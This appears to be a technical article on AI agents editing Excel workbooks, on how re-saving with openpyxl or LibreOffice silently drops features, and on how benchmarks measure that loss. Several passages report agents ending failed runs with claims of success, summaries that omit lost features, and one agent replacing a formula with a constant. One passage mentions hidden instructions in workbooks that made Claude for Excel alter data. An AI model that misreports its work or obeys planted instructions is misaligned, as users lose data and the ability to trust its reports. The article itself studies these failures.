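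That advice covers formulas the agent writes, but a user's workbook may already contain `XLOOKUP` formulas that work in Excel. The recalculation step presumably turns these into errors as well. An agent might then "repair" them, because both versions of the skill require a workbook without formula errors. As a safeguard, the 2026 version has the agent look up the cell's cached value in the original file before deciding that an error was already there. If the original has a number and the new file has `#NAME?`, the error came from the edit or one of the two saves.

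The script reports "success" when LibreOffice finds no formula errors in the cells. It doesn't compare charts, pivot tables or drop-downs with the original. Neither version of the skill explains what the LibreOffice save does to a macro that openpyxl has kept.

For some edits, the editing script in Nous Research's *Xlsx* can avoid the second round trip by setting a flag that makes Excel or LibreOffice recalculate the workbook when someone opens it. Until then, programs that only read stored values will still get blanks. An agent could also run LibreOffice on a spare copy to check for formula errors, then deliver the version that LibreOffice hasn't changed.

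### How the two saves destroy an external link

The order of the two round trips matters, for example, when a workbook links to another workbook. Suppose cell D7 in the budget converts the travel budget into dollars with the formula `=C7*'[1]Sheet1'!$B$1`, where `[1]` stands for `rates.xlsx` and the exchange rate is 1.1. Before the edit, D7 shows 44,000.

The file caches the result of this calculation, 44,000, beside the formula in D7, and the exchange rate, 1.1, inside the external link in `externalLink1.xml`. openpyxl removes the cached result whenever it saves a formula, but it keeps the exchange rate because `keep_links` is on by default.

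LibreOffice can normally rely on the formula results stored in a workbook. In 2014 its developers made it load stored text results in the same way as stored numbers, according to a thread on LibreOffice's bug tracker. A user in that thread had to force a recalculation before LibreOffice offered its command for editing links, which suggests that it had shown the stored results without contacting the linked file.

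When openpyxl saves the workbook, it drops the stored result of a formula that refers to another file. According to the 2026 skill file, LibreOffice then has to resolve the reference itself, but the other file is rarely in the agent's sandbox. Without it, LibreOffice writes `#NAME?` into the cell and deletes every external link in the workbook.

| Item in the file | Original | After openpyxl | After LibreOffice |
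|---|---|---|---|
| Travel budget in C7 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Cached result in D7 | 44,000 | Missing | `#NAME?` |
| Exchange rate stored in the link | 1.1 | 1.1 | Deleted with the link |
| Path to `rates.xlsx` | Present | Present, possibly damaged | Deleted with the link |

After the first save, Excel could still calculate D7 if the link were intact. After the second, the workbook no longer contains the name of the file the formula used to read, so nobody can restore the formula without knowing it from elsewhere.

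The skill file describes the cell's cached value as "the only thing holding its data", but the link should still contain a copy of the exchange rate. LibreOffice may be unable to use that copy in this situation. Or openpyxl may already have damaged the link, as it does when Excel has stored two addresses for the other workbook. LibreOffice then couldn't connect `[1]` to anything. The skill file doesn't indicate which explanation is correct.

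`recalc.py` now refuses to run on a workbook in this state unless the agent accepts the loss by passing `--force`. Refusing is the right default, because the file from openpyxl is still repairable and the one from LibreOffice may not be. But the formula results then stay blank, and the agent has to find another way to deliver the totals.

The skill's advice is to copy the affected cells' values out of the original before saving over them. For D7, that value is 44,000, which was right for a travel budget of 40,000, but the correct figure is now 49,500. Writing the old value back would give the user a wrong number and replace the formula with a constant. An agent could instead take the exchange rate from the link in the original file and use it to check the new result.

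A link that LibreOffice keeps may still stop working. A user who filled in a supplier's order form on Linux found that LibreOffice had put `../../../../` in front of the Windows path to the linked file, and the supplier couldn't open the form in Excel. On Windows, LibreOffice cut off part of a file name that contained spaces. An older report on LibreOffice's tracker describes links to external data that disappeared after the file was saved as .xlsx.

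### Why the user may never hear about the loss

An agent may not know that a workbook contains a particular feature. For a quick look at a workbook, the 2026 skill recommends markitdown, a program that converts each sheet to plain text. To read a financial model, it recommends loading the file twice with openpyxl, once for the formulas and once for their results. Both are sensible ways to find a figure such as the travel budget, but neither would show the agent a slicer or a text box.

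Python sends openpyxl's warnings about extensions to the script's error output. Anthropic's documentation shows that Claude receives this output along with the script's ordinary output and a return code, where 0 means success. A warning doesn't change the return code, so Claude can read that openpyxl will remove a data validation extension and still continue. Developers who use Claude through its API get the same output and can decide whether to show it, so the person who asked for the edit may see only the final answer.

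Agents usually check their work, but their instructions direct them to the cells they changed. The sample script in *HybridCUA* reads the edited column back from the saved file. *MindMemOS* recommends checking at least two or three representative values or formulas, and Nous Research's *Xlsx* recommends printing the edited range again. In *EfficientSkill*, agents settled into inspecting the workbook, computing and verifying the answer, and submitting it. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 93.2% of its spreadsheet runs in three turns, which is efficient for getting a value right but leaves little room for comparing the rest of the file.

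The agent can't detect the lost drop-down by checking more cells or by comparing everything openpyxl can load, because openpyxl never reads the drop-down in the budget's extension list. It finds no such rule in either the original or the saved file, so the two look identical to the agent.

To find the difference, the agent has to look inside the archives. Claude's sandbox includes `unzip`, so Claude could list the parts of both files and search each sheet for extension lists. The list of parts would show a missing slicer or macro, but not the missing drop-down, because the drop-down is stored inside a sheet that exists in both files.

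The agent then writes a summary for the user, such as "I changed the travel budget to 45,000 and recalculated the totals," which would be true but would leave out the missing drop-down. This last step is an inference. The skill files and the sandbox's documentation show where warnings go and what agents are told to check, but they contain no session in which an agent read a warning and failed to mention it. An agent could pass the warning on, and a careful one should, but Anthropic's two versions and Nous Research's *Xlsx* contain no instruction to do so. Some losses, such as text boxes, produce no warning.

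Nous Research's skill does include one script, `xlsx_restructure.py`, that reports its limits well. It inserts or deletes rows, corrects formulas, named ranges and validation rules to match, and then prints a list of what it couldn't move, including charts and images. The agent gets this list with every result, so it doesn't have to know the library's limits in advance.

### A user's experience with Claude Cowork

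tommyguy, in *Using Claude Cowork with Excel*, describes using Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files, to update several financial workbooks. According to the post, Cowork saves a copy of the workbook and edits it with openpyxl, without running Excel. tommyguy advises keeping a backup and opening every edited workbook in Excel to check calculated cells, formatting and named ranges.

The post lists risks to macros, pivot tables, charts, conditional formatting and drop-downs, but gives few details of actual losses. It also underestimates some of these risks, because openpyxl can remove validation rules and damage charts anywhere in the workbook. tommyguy warns only that it may remove validation rules from cells it writes to and may damage a chart if it writes into the chart's source data. A user who checks only the edited area could miss losses elsewhere.

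tommyguy also recommends keeping the extension .xlsm for workbooks with macros. That is necessary but not sufficient, since the agent also has to load the file with `keep_vba`. Another recommendation is to describe the workbook's formulas and dynamic elements to Cowork in detail. This can help with problems the agent can fix, such as references that no longer match after it inserts a row. A description of a slicer won't make openpyxl able to save it, though it might persuade the agent to choose another method.

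The most concrete case in the thread is tommyguy's monthly portfolio update. Cowork copies positions downloaded from the broker Schwab into a workbook that gets share prices through a live data connection in Excel. If the download contains a new stock, inserting a row for it breaks the references below and the price lookups. tommyguy therefore has Cowork stop and list any new stocks, then adds their rows and price connections in Excel, saves the workbook and lets Cowork finish the update.

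## 2024 to 2026: what benchmarks have measured

Most benchmarks for spreadsheet agents check only the cells that should have changed, much as the agents themselves do. An agent can therefore drop a chart from another sheet and still get full marks. In 2026, researchers began to check the rest of the file too, and they found many unrequested changes. But no published benchmark appears to report how often agents lose each workbook feature.

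### Comparing cell values

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned 912 questions from Excel forums and blogs into tasks. Annotators gave each task an answer range, such as D2:D6. A language model wrote a script for each task. The grader usually ran the script on three versions of the workbook with different data, then compared the values in the answer range with the correct ones.

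Using three versions catches a script that works for only one set of numbers. It doesn't catch feature loss, because a missing drop-down list doesn't change the values in the answer range. If this grader scored the change to C7 in `budget.xlsm`, with C7 as the answer range, a pandas script that overwrote the file and lost its formulas, chart and macro would pass as long as C7 on the Budget sheet contained 45,000.

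The choice of tasks also hid the loss of workbook features. Ma and colleagues wanted tasks that would work in any spreadsheet program, so they discarded forum posts with keywords such as "buttons" and "forms" and tried to exclude content that only Excel supports. That makes sense for a test of data handling, but it removes many of the workbooks with features that could be lost in a re-save. According to *Back to the Future*, the benchmark's description mentions charts and pivot tables, but its tasks don't include them.

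*SpreadsheetBench 2*, from June 2026, checks far more cells. Its 321 tasks use business workbooks with an average of 11.8 sheets. Most tasks have two scores:

- Modification is the share of target cells (those that should change) whose computed values are right. It ignores side effects elsewhere.
- Accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches the reference file, including cells that should have stayed the same.

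Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a current model, was the best of the eight tested. On financial modelling tasks, it scored 89.69% for Modification and 34% for Accuracy. These tasks had an average of 1,164.5 target cells, and one wrong target cell is enough to fail a task, so the gap between the two scores is not evidence of damage outside the target.

A smaller comparison in the same paper has the same ambiguity. The model GLM-5 did 50 tasks in several agent programs. Modification was similar in all of them, but Accuracy was much lower in general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code. Those agents may have changed more cells that they should have left alone, or made small mistakes in the target cells in more tasks.

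Even the stricter score covers only cells. Macros, pivot caches and validation rules are not cells, so losing them doesn't affect it. A pivot table that has become plain text passes as well, because its totals are still in the right cells. If the comparison uses computed values, as it does for target cells, a formula replaced by its current result also passes. (Stale formula results can mislead graders too, but that is a separate problem.)

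For the 24 tasks that ask for charts, a vision model checks the output against criteria written by experts, such as whether the plotted values match the source data. These criteria concern the requested chart, so the check is unlikely to detect that an older chart has disappeared.

### Graders that ignore existing content

*Back to the Future* tests whether agents can recreate charts, pivot tables and conditional formats. The researchers made its 150 tasks by removing these objects from real workbooks. The grader compares each recreated pivot table with the original by sheet, row and column fields, data field names and source columns.

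But the grader compares only changes from the starting workbook, and "pre-existing content is ignored". An agent that added the requested chart but lost an old pivot table on saving could score the same as one that kept it. The grader also ignores a chart's colours and legend style and a conditional format's colours and borders, which are among the details openpyxl can lose. The benchmark excludes data validation because the researchers limited it to objects that produce new analysis.

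In the same paper, among runs that scored below 10%, 80.7% of those by Claude models and 43.2% of those by GPT models ended with a message claiming success. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better. Still, an agent that doesn't notice it has failed to create a requested chart is unlikely to notice that it has lost an existing chart the user never mentioned.

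Reference files can hide losses too. In *CUA-Gym*, the reference file is a modified duplicate of the starting workbook. If the task builders and the agent both save with openpyxl, both files can be missing the same features, and even comparing every part of the two files would not reveal the loss. To find it, the grader has to compare the agent's file with the starting workbook.

### A penalty for unintended damage

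Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, subtract points for damage. Their benchmark has 100 long office tasks, and 24 of the 115 files that agents must deliver are workbooks. A program first checks whether each file opens and is usable. If any of these checks fails, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the program adds points for completed requirements, subtracts points for unintended damage and calculates:

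`score = max(0, points gained − penalties) / maximum points`

The penalty is a good idea, but the published scores don't show how much damage the agents did. On a 20-point task, an agent that gains 12 points and loses 5 for deleting a chart scores 35%, the same as an agent that gains 7 and damages nothing. The best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91 out of 100, compared with 27.79 for the best human submissions, and either average could include many penalties or few.

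The limit at zero also hides some damage, because an agent with no points can't lose any. Zhou and colleagues justify the limit by pointing out that nobody can list every possible failure in advance. For the same reason, the program can penalise a lost drop-down only if someone thought to write a check for it.

### OfficeEditBench: separate checks for protected content

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, the most relevant benchmark so far. Its 170 tasks involve editing existing workbooks, presentations and documents. The results date from September 2026 and cover WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex.

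Each task has a contract with two kinds of checks. Target checks test whether the agent made the required changes. Preservation checks compare protected content, such as other cells, formulas and notes, with the starting file. A result passes only if it meets every condition in the contract.

Wu and Wu also score answers out of 100, with 70 points for the requested change on the easy tasks. To test their grader, they added an unrelated change to each of 50 correct answers, such as overwriting a cell on another sheet. All 50 altered answers failed, but they still scored 90 on average. A benchmark that published only average scores would make such results look almost perfect.

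The table shows how many results met the full contract:

| Tier | Type of task | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A small edit to one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | A business edit, sometimes across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | Related edits to a workbook, a presentation and a document | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the easy tier, Codex passed all 50 target checks but met only 42 contracts. All eight failures were workbooks in which a hidden worksheet named Lists had become visible, which Wu and Wu confirmed in `xl/workbook.xml`. The other structures they checked still matched the originals, including the sheet order, frozen panes, merged cells, tables, hidden rows and columns, and the number of charts and images.

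WorkBuddy and Doubao passed the same eight tasks, so the requested edits didn't require making the sheet visible. The same change in eight files probably came from how Codex's software saved them, rather than from eight separate decisions. But Wu and Wu don't identify a library or program as the cause.

A visible list is a minor nuisance, since the user can hide it again. Other changes could matter more, and Wu and Wu don't list drop-downs, conditional formats or named ranges among the structures that match. If the sheet contains choices for drop-downs, as its name suggests, those drop-downs could be intact, or they could be missing without affecting the result.

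On the medium tier, WorkBuddy made every required change in 45 tasks but failed the contract in eight of them. Codex made every required change in 49 tasks but failed the contract in five of them. Comparable figures for Doubao aren't available.

One medium task shows why graders should test formulas as well as values. WorkBuddy returned a workbook with the right numbers, but it failed a check of whether the formula responded to its source data. According to the person who ran WorkBuddy, it had replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a constant. The stored results confirm that the check failed but don't show why.

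On the hard tier, no product met a single contract, although WorkBuddy returned readable files for 46 tasks, Doubao for 50 and Codex for 49. None of these results contained all the required changes, so they would have failed even without the preservation checks. The check on spreadsheet cells and formulas outside the target failed in many of them:

| Product | Results with readable files | Failed the check on other cells and formulas |
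|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 46 | 33 (72%) |
| Doubao | 50 | 44 (88%) |
| Codex | 49 | 35 (71%) |

### What the failed checks can and cannot show

These high failure rates don't measure how often agents lose workbook features. The check covers any cell or formula outside the target, so an agent can fail it by writing a note in the wrong place. An agent that loses a slicer might still pass. A failure also doesn't show how many cells differed or whether the differences mattered.

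Some failed checks may be unfair to the agent. In one medium task, Codex was told to list cancelled flights separately and added a row for them on the Review sheet. The grader counted that row as a change outside the target. In another, Codex put the exact approved value, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, in a chart and failed because the reference value was rounded to 20.0755.

Nobody has yet independently reviewed the results to find out how common such cases are. Wu and Wu propose that two qualified people examine 72 results without knowing which product made them. The 50 hard tasks also share only four sets of source material, so one badly designed check could cause many failures.

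The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the products. Some WorkBuddy results come from repeated attempts and some Doubao results from reruns, and there is no complete record of how much time or computing each product used.

### How the graders would treat the example workbook

Suppose an agent correctly changes C7 in an .xlsx copy of the budget but introduces one other fault. The table shows whether three of the graders would probably detect that fault, judging by their published descriptions. The answer range for the first SpreadsheetBench is C7.

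| Other fault in the workbook | First SpreadsheetBench | Accuracy in SpreadsheetBench 2 | Easy tier of OfficeEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in another cell | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden sheet made visible | No | No | Yes |
| Chart missing | No | No | Yes, because the number of charts changes |
| Chart present but without its background colour | No | No | Probably not |
| Pivot table turned into ordinary cells | No | No | Probably not |
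| Drop-down of cost categories missing | No | No | Probably not |

OfficeEditBench is the best of the three for this purpose. It would still need checks for pivot tables, validation rules and conditional formats, and those checks would have to read the XML directly instead of relying on openpyxl.

### Saving without an edit

In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) used a simpler test for damage caused by saving. They opened 28 PowerPoint presentations in different programs, saved them without editing and compared each shape's appearance with the original. They matched shapes by text and position because some programs renumber them.

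| How the presentation was saved | Presentations saved | Median share of shapes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct XML editing | 28 of 28 | 0% |
| LibreOffice 24.2 | 28 of 28 | 4.5% |
| Google Slides | 19 of 28 | 19.4% |

Most of the changes in Google Slides came from substituted fonts, charts turned into pictures, and lost equations and slide transitions. Its size limits excluded the other nine presentations.

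The 0% for direct XML editing is unsurprising, because a program that changes only the affected parts has nothing to change when there is no edit, so the result doesn't show that the method is safe for real edits. The comparison also covered only appearance, so it could miss the loss of invisible features such as macros.

Every difference in this test must come from opening and saving the file, so nobody has to decide whether the user's request allowed a change, as they did with the row of cancelled flights. For tasks with real edits, Kim and colleagues label each shape on the slides to be edited as one that must change, may change or must stay the same. A "may change" label could have prevented the dispute over that row.

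There appears to be no published research that tests what a collection of workbooks loses when a program loads and saves them without editing them. Many openpyxl bug reports describe this test on a single file. But people write such reports when something has gone wrong, so counting them wouldn't give a failure rate.

A version for workbooks wouldn't need a language model, so it would take few resources to run. It would have to compare the contents of the file archives as well as how the sheets look. It should test openpyxl with and without `keep_vba`, LibreOffice, and openpyxl followed by LibreOffice, the combination used in Anthropic's recalculation step. Saving the same files in Excel would show which differences are normal. The benchmark should report a separate loss rate for each feature, calculated only from workbooks that contain that feature.

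### How common the features are

Estimating how many users are affected also requires knowing how many workbooks contain each feature. *Back to the Future* counts features in two collections that researchers often use. The Enron collection contains workbooks from the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and FUSE contains spreadsheets from a public web archive.

| Feature | Share of Enron files | Share of FUSE files |
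|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 58.09% | 4.60% |
| Charts | 10.62% | 0.53% |
| Conditional formatting | 2.98% | 0.45% |
| Pivot tables | 1.58% | 0.039% |
| Data validation | 0.54% | 0.75% |
| Sparklines | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and Hermans (2018), in *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas*, got similar results for Enron, with charts in 1,721 of 15,799 workbooks (11%) and pivot tables in 244 (1.5%). In EUSES, an older collection of 4,473 readable workbooks, the shares were 8% and 0.4%.

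Their method shows how easily such surveys can miss features. The library they had used in earlier studies couldn't analyse charts or pivot tables, so they wrote a new tool that ran inside Excel. It found charts in 340 EUSES workbooks. An earlier study had found only 105 because it counted chart sheets but not charts embedded in ordinary sheets. A survey that used openpyxl to count drop-downs would similarly miss those in extension lists.

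These collections are a poor guide to the workbooks people give to agents in 2026. The Enron files are older than the .xlsx format, so they contain no Excel sparklines and can't show how often Excel now stores drop-downs in extension lists. FUSE is much larger, but fewer than 5% of its files contain a formula, which suggests most are simple tables published on the web. People probably ask agents to edit more complex workbooks, such as budgets and reports they use every month, but none of these surveys tests that.

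The figures also leave out macros, named ranges, text boxes and external links. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (2011) analysed more than 65,000 spreadsheets from two finance departments and found "extensive linking of spreadsheets", but its conclusion doesn't give a percentage. It also calls for organisations to make real spreadsheets available to researchers. Recent files of that kind would be the best material for a re-save test, because researchers could measure both how common each feature is and how often agents lose it.

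## 2025 and 2026: ways to edit a workbook without rebuilding it

An agent can avoid most re-save losses by having Excel save the workbook, or by changing only the affected parts of the archive and copying the others. Excel can save its own features, and a copied part stays intact even if the program copying it can't read it. Neither approach stops an agent from entering a wrong number, so it's worth comparing the workbook before and after the edit in both cases.

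### How the Excel assistants change an open workbook

Copilot in Excel, Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel all work in a panel beside an open workbook. Copilot is Microsoft's own assistant. The other two are add-ins, small web applications that send commands to Excel through a JavaScript interface. To change the travel budget, an add-in could run code like this:

```js
await Excel.run(async (context) => {
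  const sheet = context.workbook.worksheets.getItem("Budget");
  sheet.getRange("C7").values = [[45000]];
  await context.sync();
});
```

The whole edit then takes four steps:

1. Excel opens `budget.xlsm` and loads its sheets, charts, rules, macros and links.
2. The assistant reads the cells it needs and sends a command to change C7.
3. Excel changes the cell and recalculates the formulas that depend on it.
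4. Excel writes the file from its own object model.

Excel rebuilds the file in step 4, much as openpyxl does, but its object model includes the drop-down of cost categories, the borders of the data bars and any text boxes, so these survive even if the assistant never read them. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* says Copilot updates a workbook "using Excel's built-in features".

This makes an assistant's limits much less dangerous than openpyxl's, because Excel still saves features the assistant can't edit. For example, Claude for Excel doesn't support macros, but the printout macro should survive as long as the file stays an .xlsm.

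| Product | What its documentation lists as unsupported | Where it can edit workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel | No particular workbook feature, but it needs automatic calculation and rejects files in the Strict Open XML format | Excel on Windows, Mac and the web, with iPad and iPhone to follow |
| Claude for Excel | Data tables, macros and VBA | Excel on the web, and recent versions on Windows and Mac |
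| ChatGPT for Excel | VBA and macros "may not be fully supported" | Excel; a version for Google Sheets also exists |

A data table here is a grid that recalculates a model for many input values. The limits for Claude come from Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, as of October 2026. A year earlier, when the add-in was a research preview, Anthropic also listed pivot tables, conditional formatting and data validation as unsupported, so older advice about it can be out of date.

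Microsoft doesn't name any feature that Copilot can't edit, but that is weak evidence that Copilot can edit every feature. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to duplicate an important file before starting. When ChatGPT works in Google Sheets, Excel doesn't save the file, so the points here about Excel's object model don't apply.

### What in-application editing costs

The assistants need a running copy of Excel and a suitable subscription. Claude for Excel doesn't run in the 2016 and 2019 versions that companies bought outright, and the Linux sandboxes where many agents work can't run desktop Excel.

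Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, ran into these drawbacks when they trained agents to edit workbooks in real Excel. They chose Excel partly because other programs lack many of its newer functions. To score a result, their system had to open the workbook in Excel, recalculate it and compare it with a reference file, a process they say can be slow and depends on Windows. They therefore built a queue that lets the training program submit a workbook and collect the score later. They also gave each run its own folder so that parallel agents couldn't overwrite each other's files. The score covers only the cells that the task specifies, so the experiment doesn't show how well Excel preserved everything else.

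The add-ins are also hard to automate. *SpreadsheetBench 2* had people operate the products by hand because no common programming interface was available. A company that wants to update 300 budgets overnight would have the same problem.

The assistants are convenient because they work directly in the open file, but this also creates some of the risk. If Excel's AutoSave is on, their changes soon reach the original, where colleagues who share the workbook can see them. Microsoft points users to the undo command and earlier versions of the file, but these help only if someone notices the mistake.

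An assistant may also add things nobody requested. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, Claude highlights the cells it changes and adds explanatory comments. An optional setting makes it keep a record on a new sheet named Claude Log. The record is useful for reviewing the edit, but the budget's owner may want to remove the sheet before sending the file.

A separate risk is that workbooks from outside sources can contain hidden instructions to an AI model. Anthropic reports that in its tests, such instructions in some cases made Claude for Excel change important data, and it recommends using the tool only with trusted files.

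### Benchmarks of the add-ins

Keeping Excel's features doesn't guarantee a good workbook. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on financial modelling tasks, such as building a ten-year model of a company acquisition from a PDF. Experts who inspected the results found that the Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel add-ins produced worse workbooks than Claude's web version. The add-ins often used inconsistent font colours and left out unit labels. They also tended to enter calculated values where the workbook needed formulas, although the values were usually correct.

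Typing in calculated values instead of formulas is a problem in existing workbooks too. If an assistant calculates the budget's new total itself and types it over the formula in C11, Excel will save the number and the formula will be lost.

But MBABench didn't test preservation. Its tasks end with a new workbook, which Yen and colleagues grade for accuracy, formulas and formatting, so there are no old drop-downs or macros to lose. They also can't see how the commercial products work internally and caution that they can't determine what causes the differences. The web version's better scores therefore don't show that it's safe to let it re-save `budget.xlsm` with openpyxl.

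*SpreadsheetBench 2* also compares four products on 30 difficult tasks. Claude for Excel did best but scored only 15.4%. These scores don't measure preservation either.

### Changing C7 directly in the archive

Direct XML editing needs neither Excel nor a spreadsheet library. A script can make the example edit with Python's standard library, but it first has to find the XML file for the Budget sheet. The sheet's entry in `xl/workbook.xml` has a relationship identifier, and `xl/_rels/workbook.xml.rels` maps that identifier to a file. Here the file is `sheet1.xml`, but the number in a file name doesn't have to match the sheet's position.

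Inside that part, the cell might look like this:

```xml
<c r="C7" s="4"><v>40000</v></c>
```

The attribute `s` is the number of the cell's style, so it should stay as it is. The next script changes the value, sets the workbook to recalculate and copies everything else:

```python
import re, zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile("budget.xlsm") as old, \
     zipfile.ZipFile("budget-edited.xlsm", "x") as new:
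    for item in old.infolist():
        data = old.read(item)
        if item.filename == "xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml":
            data, n = re.subn(rb'(<c r="C7"[^>]*><v>)40000(</v>)',
                              rb'\g<1>45000\g<2>', data)
            assert n == 1
        elif item.filename == "xl/workbook.xml":
            assert b"<calcPr " in data and b"fullCalcOnLoad" not in data
            data = data.replace(b"<calcPr ", b'<calcPr fullCalcOnLoad="1" ', 1)
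        new.writestr(item, data)
```

The mode `"x"` prevents Python from overwriting an existing file. The two `assert` lines stop the script if the XML isn't in the expected form, for example because C7 contains a formula. A failed check can leave an incomplete new file, but the original is unchanged.

The setting `fullCalcOnLoad` makes Excel recalculate every formula when it opens the workbook. Until then, the total in C11 and the dollar amount in D7 are out of date. To avoid this, the script could calculate the new results itself, using the exchange rate cached in `externalLink1.xml` for D7, and write them into the cells. For a workbook with hundreds of dependent formulas, the script would need a calculation engine.

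Two more copies of the old number may remain. One is in the pivot cache, and a script can add `refreshOnLoad="1"` to the cache definition, either directly or through openpyxl. The other is in the chart part, which usually stores the plotted values. Excel redraws the chart from the cells, but a previewer may draw it from the stored values.

Other small edits need more care:

- If the cell contains text, changing "Travel" in the shared strings table would change every cell that uses the same entry. The script should add a new entry, or store the new text inside the cell as an inline string.
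- If a number replaces a formula, the script has to remove the `f` element. It also has to remove the cell from `calcChain.xml`, a part that lists the formula cells in calculation order, or Excel may want to repair the file. Several cells can share one formula, and deleting the cell that holds its text breaks the others.
- If the edit inserts a row, the script has to renumber all later rows and correct every formula, named range, drop-down, conditional format and chart that refers to them.

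A workbook that needs a password to open isn't an ordinary ZIP archive, so this method doesn't work until someone removes the encryption.

For an edit like the one in C7, though, direct editing changes less of the file than any other method, because only two parts differ from the original.

### Two edits that went wrong

Agents have had trouble with XML in practice. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write and improve their own skill files over a series of tasks. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill a hospital workbook with formulas. It used openpyxl, which saved the formulas without results. The model then wrote the results directly into the sheet's XML.

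When the agent checked its work, it found that some formulas had become plain values, so it went back to the original workbook and built everything again. In the final check, the workbook had 167 formula cells, all with cached results. The agent could recover because the task required a separate output file, which left the original intact.

The skill file from this task recommends patching the XML only once, on the grounds that repeated patching corrupts formulas. That explanation is doubtful, because the script in the skill file changes only the formulas' results, so running it twice shouldn't remove the formulas. Zhao and colleagues summarise the agent's faulty patch but don't print its code, so the cause remains unclear.

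The script is a good illustration of part copying, since it rewrites one sheet and copies the rest of the archive. But it also has faults that matter for a workbook like the budget:

- It reads formulas from the active sheet, the one that was open when someone last saved the file, but always writes the results to `sheet1.xml`. If Summary is the active sheet, a result from Summary could overwrite a number on Budget.
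- It parses and regenerates the whole sheet with Python's ElementTree library, which omits namespace declarations that no tag or attribute name uses. Sheets written by Excel often list such namespaces by their short names in an attribute called `mc:Ignorable`. If the declarations disappear, Excel can treat the sheet as damaged.

The second fault probably didn't affect the hospital workbook, because openpyxl had already replaced Excel's XML with its own simpler version. openpyxl had also dropped any features it couldn't represent, and patching can't restore them.

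Zhao and colleagues found that mistakes in an agent's skill files often carried over to later tasks. A script that worked once on a simple workbook could therefore damage more complicated ones.

The other edit is the hand-written chart in *SpreadsheetBench 2* that the evaluation program couldn't find. The task asked for a sunburst chart of expenses by department, category and subcategory, which neither openpyxl nor XlsxWriter can create. The agent rejected simpler substitutes in order to "build the real thing". The chart might have appeared in Excel, but the published account doesn't mention whether anyone opened the workbook there.

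### Libraries and tools that keep unread parts

A part-preserving library keeps the original archive available and loads a part only when a script needs it. On saving, it writes the changed parts and copies the untouched ones for the programmer. Microsoft's Open XML SDK, for .NET languages, is designed for this kind of access. A program can use it to open one sheet and leave the chart parts alone, but the programmer still has to handle shared strings and old formula results.

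A library has to keep unknown XML inside the parts it edits, as well as copying every other part. If it regenerates the edited sheet from an incomplete object model, the budget would keep its macro and text boxes but lose the drop-down, which is in the extension list of the sheet that the script changes.

Some newer tools avoid part of the problem by supporting more features. iOfficeAI's *OfficeCLI XLSX Skill* describes a command-line program for agents on Windows, macOS and Linux. The program can add pivot tables, slicers, sparklines and several chart types that openpyxl lacks, including sunbursts. The agent in *SpreadsheetBench 2* could have used such a tool for its chart. But a program that can create a slicer won't necessarily preserve an existing one, let alone a feature it has no code for.

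The skill file is unusually frank about the program's faults, which makes it more useful than a feature list:

- Pareto charts produce invalid XML, and so do data bars without an explicit minimum and maximum.
- New formulas can be missing their cached results, and some formulas that depend on them store 0 or an old value.
- Scripts can't move or resize an existing chart. They have to delete it and create another, which could lose formatting that someone applied by hand.
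- If an agent enters a drop-down's source on the command line, the shell can put a backslash before the exclamation mark in `Lists!$A$1:$A$3`. The drop-down then has no choices, and no error appears.

For one kind of formula that the program calculates wrongly, iOfficeAI advises the agent to replace the formula with the correct number, add a comment beside it, and tell the user.

Anyone choosing a library can test it in a few minutes. The test workbook should contain a text box, a slicer, a treemap chart and a drop-down that takes its choices from another sheet. A script opens the workbook, changes one number and saves it under a new name. If the library copies unread parts, the parts for the slicer and the treemap should be byte-for-byte identical in both files. The tester should also check whether the edited sheet still has its extension list.

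### Comparing the workbook before and after

A separate program can compare the old and new files, whatever method an agent uses. It should read the files' ZIP archives directly, because openpyxl would miss the same features in both.

1. Copy the workbook, and keep the original where the agent can't write to it.
2. List the parts and features in the copy, along with the formula or constant in each cell.
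3. Make the edit and save it under a new name.
4. Make the same lists for the new file and compare them.
5. Stop if a feature is missing or if a cell outside the request has changed, and tell the user which feature or cell it is.
6. If Excel is available, open both files and look at the charts and pivot tables.

A short script can do the feature comparison in steps 2, 4 and 5:

```python
import re, zipfile
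from collections import Counter

TAGS = rb"<(?:\w+:)?(dataValidation|cfRule|definedName|sparkline|sp|pic)[\s/>]"

def inventory(path):
    found = Counter()
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
            found[re.sub(r"\d+", "", name)] += 1
            if name.endswith(".xml"):
                for tag in re.findall(TAGS, archive.read(name)):
                    found[tag.decode()] += 1
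    return found

lost = inventory("budget.xlsm") - inventory("budget-edited.xlsm")
if lost:
    raise SystemExit(f"Missing after saving: {dict(lost)}")
```

The script counts parts by type, ignoring the numbers in their names, because a library may rename `chart3.xml` to `chart1.xml`. It also counts validation rules, conditional formats, defined names, sparklines, shapes and pictures. The pattern matches both the ordinary tags and the newer ones in extension lists, so it would detect the drop-down that openpyxl removes from the budget. If anything is missing, the script exits with an error code, which is harder for an agent to overlook than an openpyxl warning.

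Some of the script's warnings will be harmless. For example, openpyxl doesn't save `calcChain.xml`, but Excel can recreate it. A practical version of the script would need a short list of such exceptions.

The larger problem is what a count can't detect:

- A chart that has lost its title or colours is still one chart.
- A drop-down can have the wrong choices or be on the wrong cells.
- If an agent deletes one conditional format and adds another, the total doesn't change.
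- A part can remain in the archive after the link to it has disappeared.
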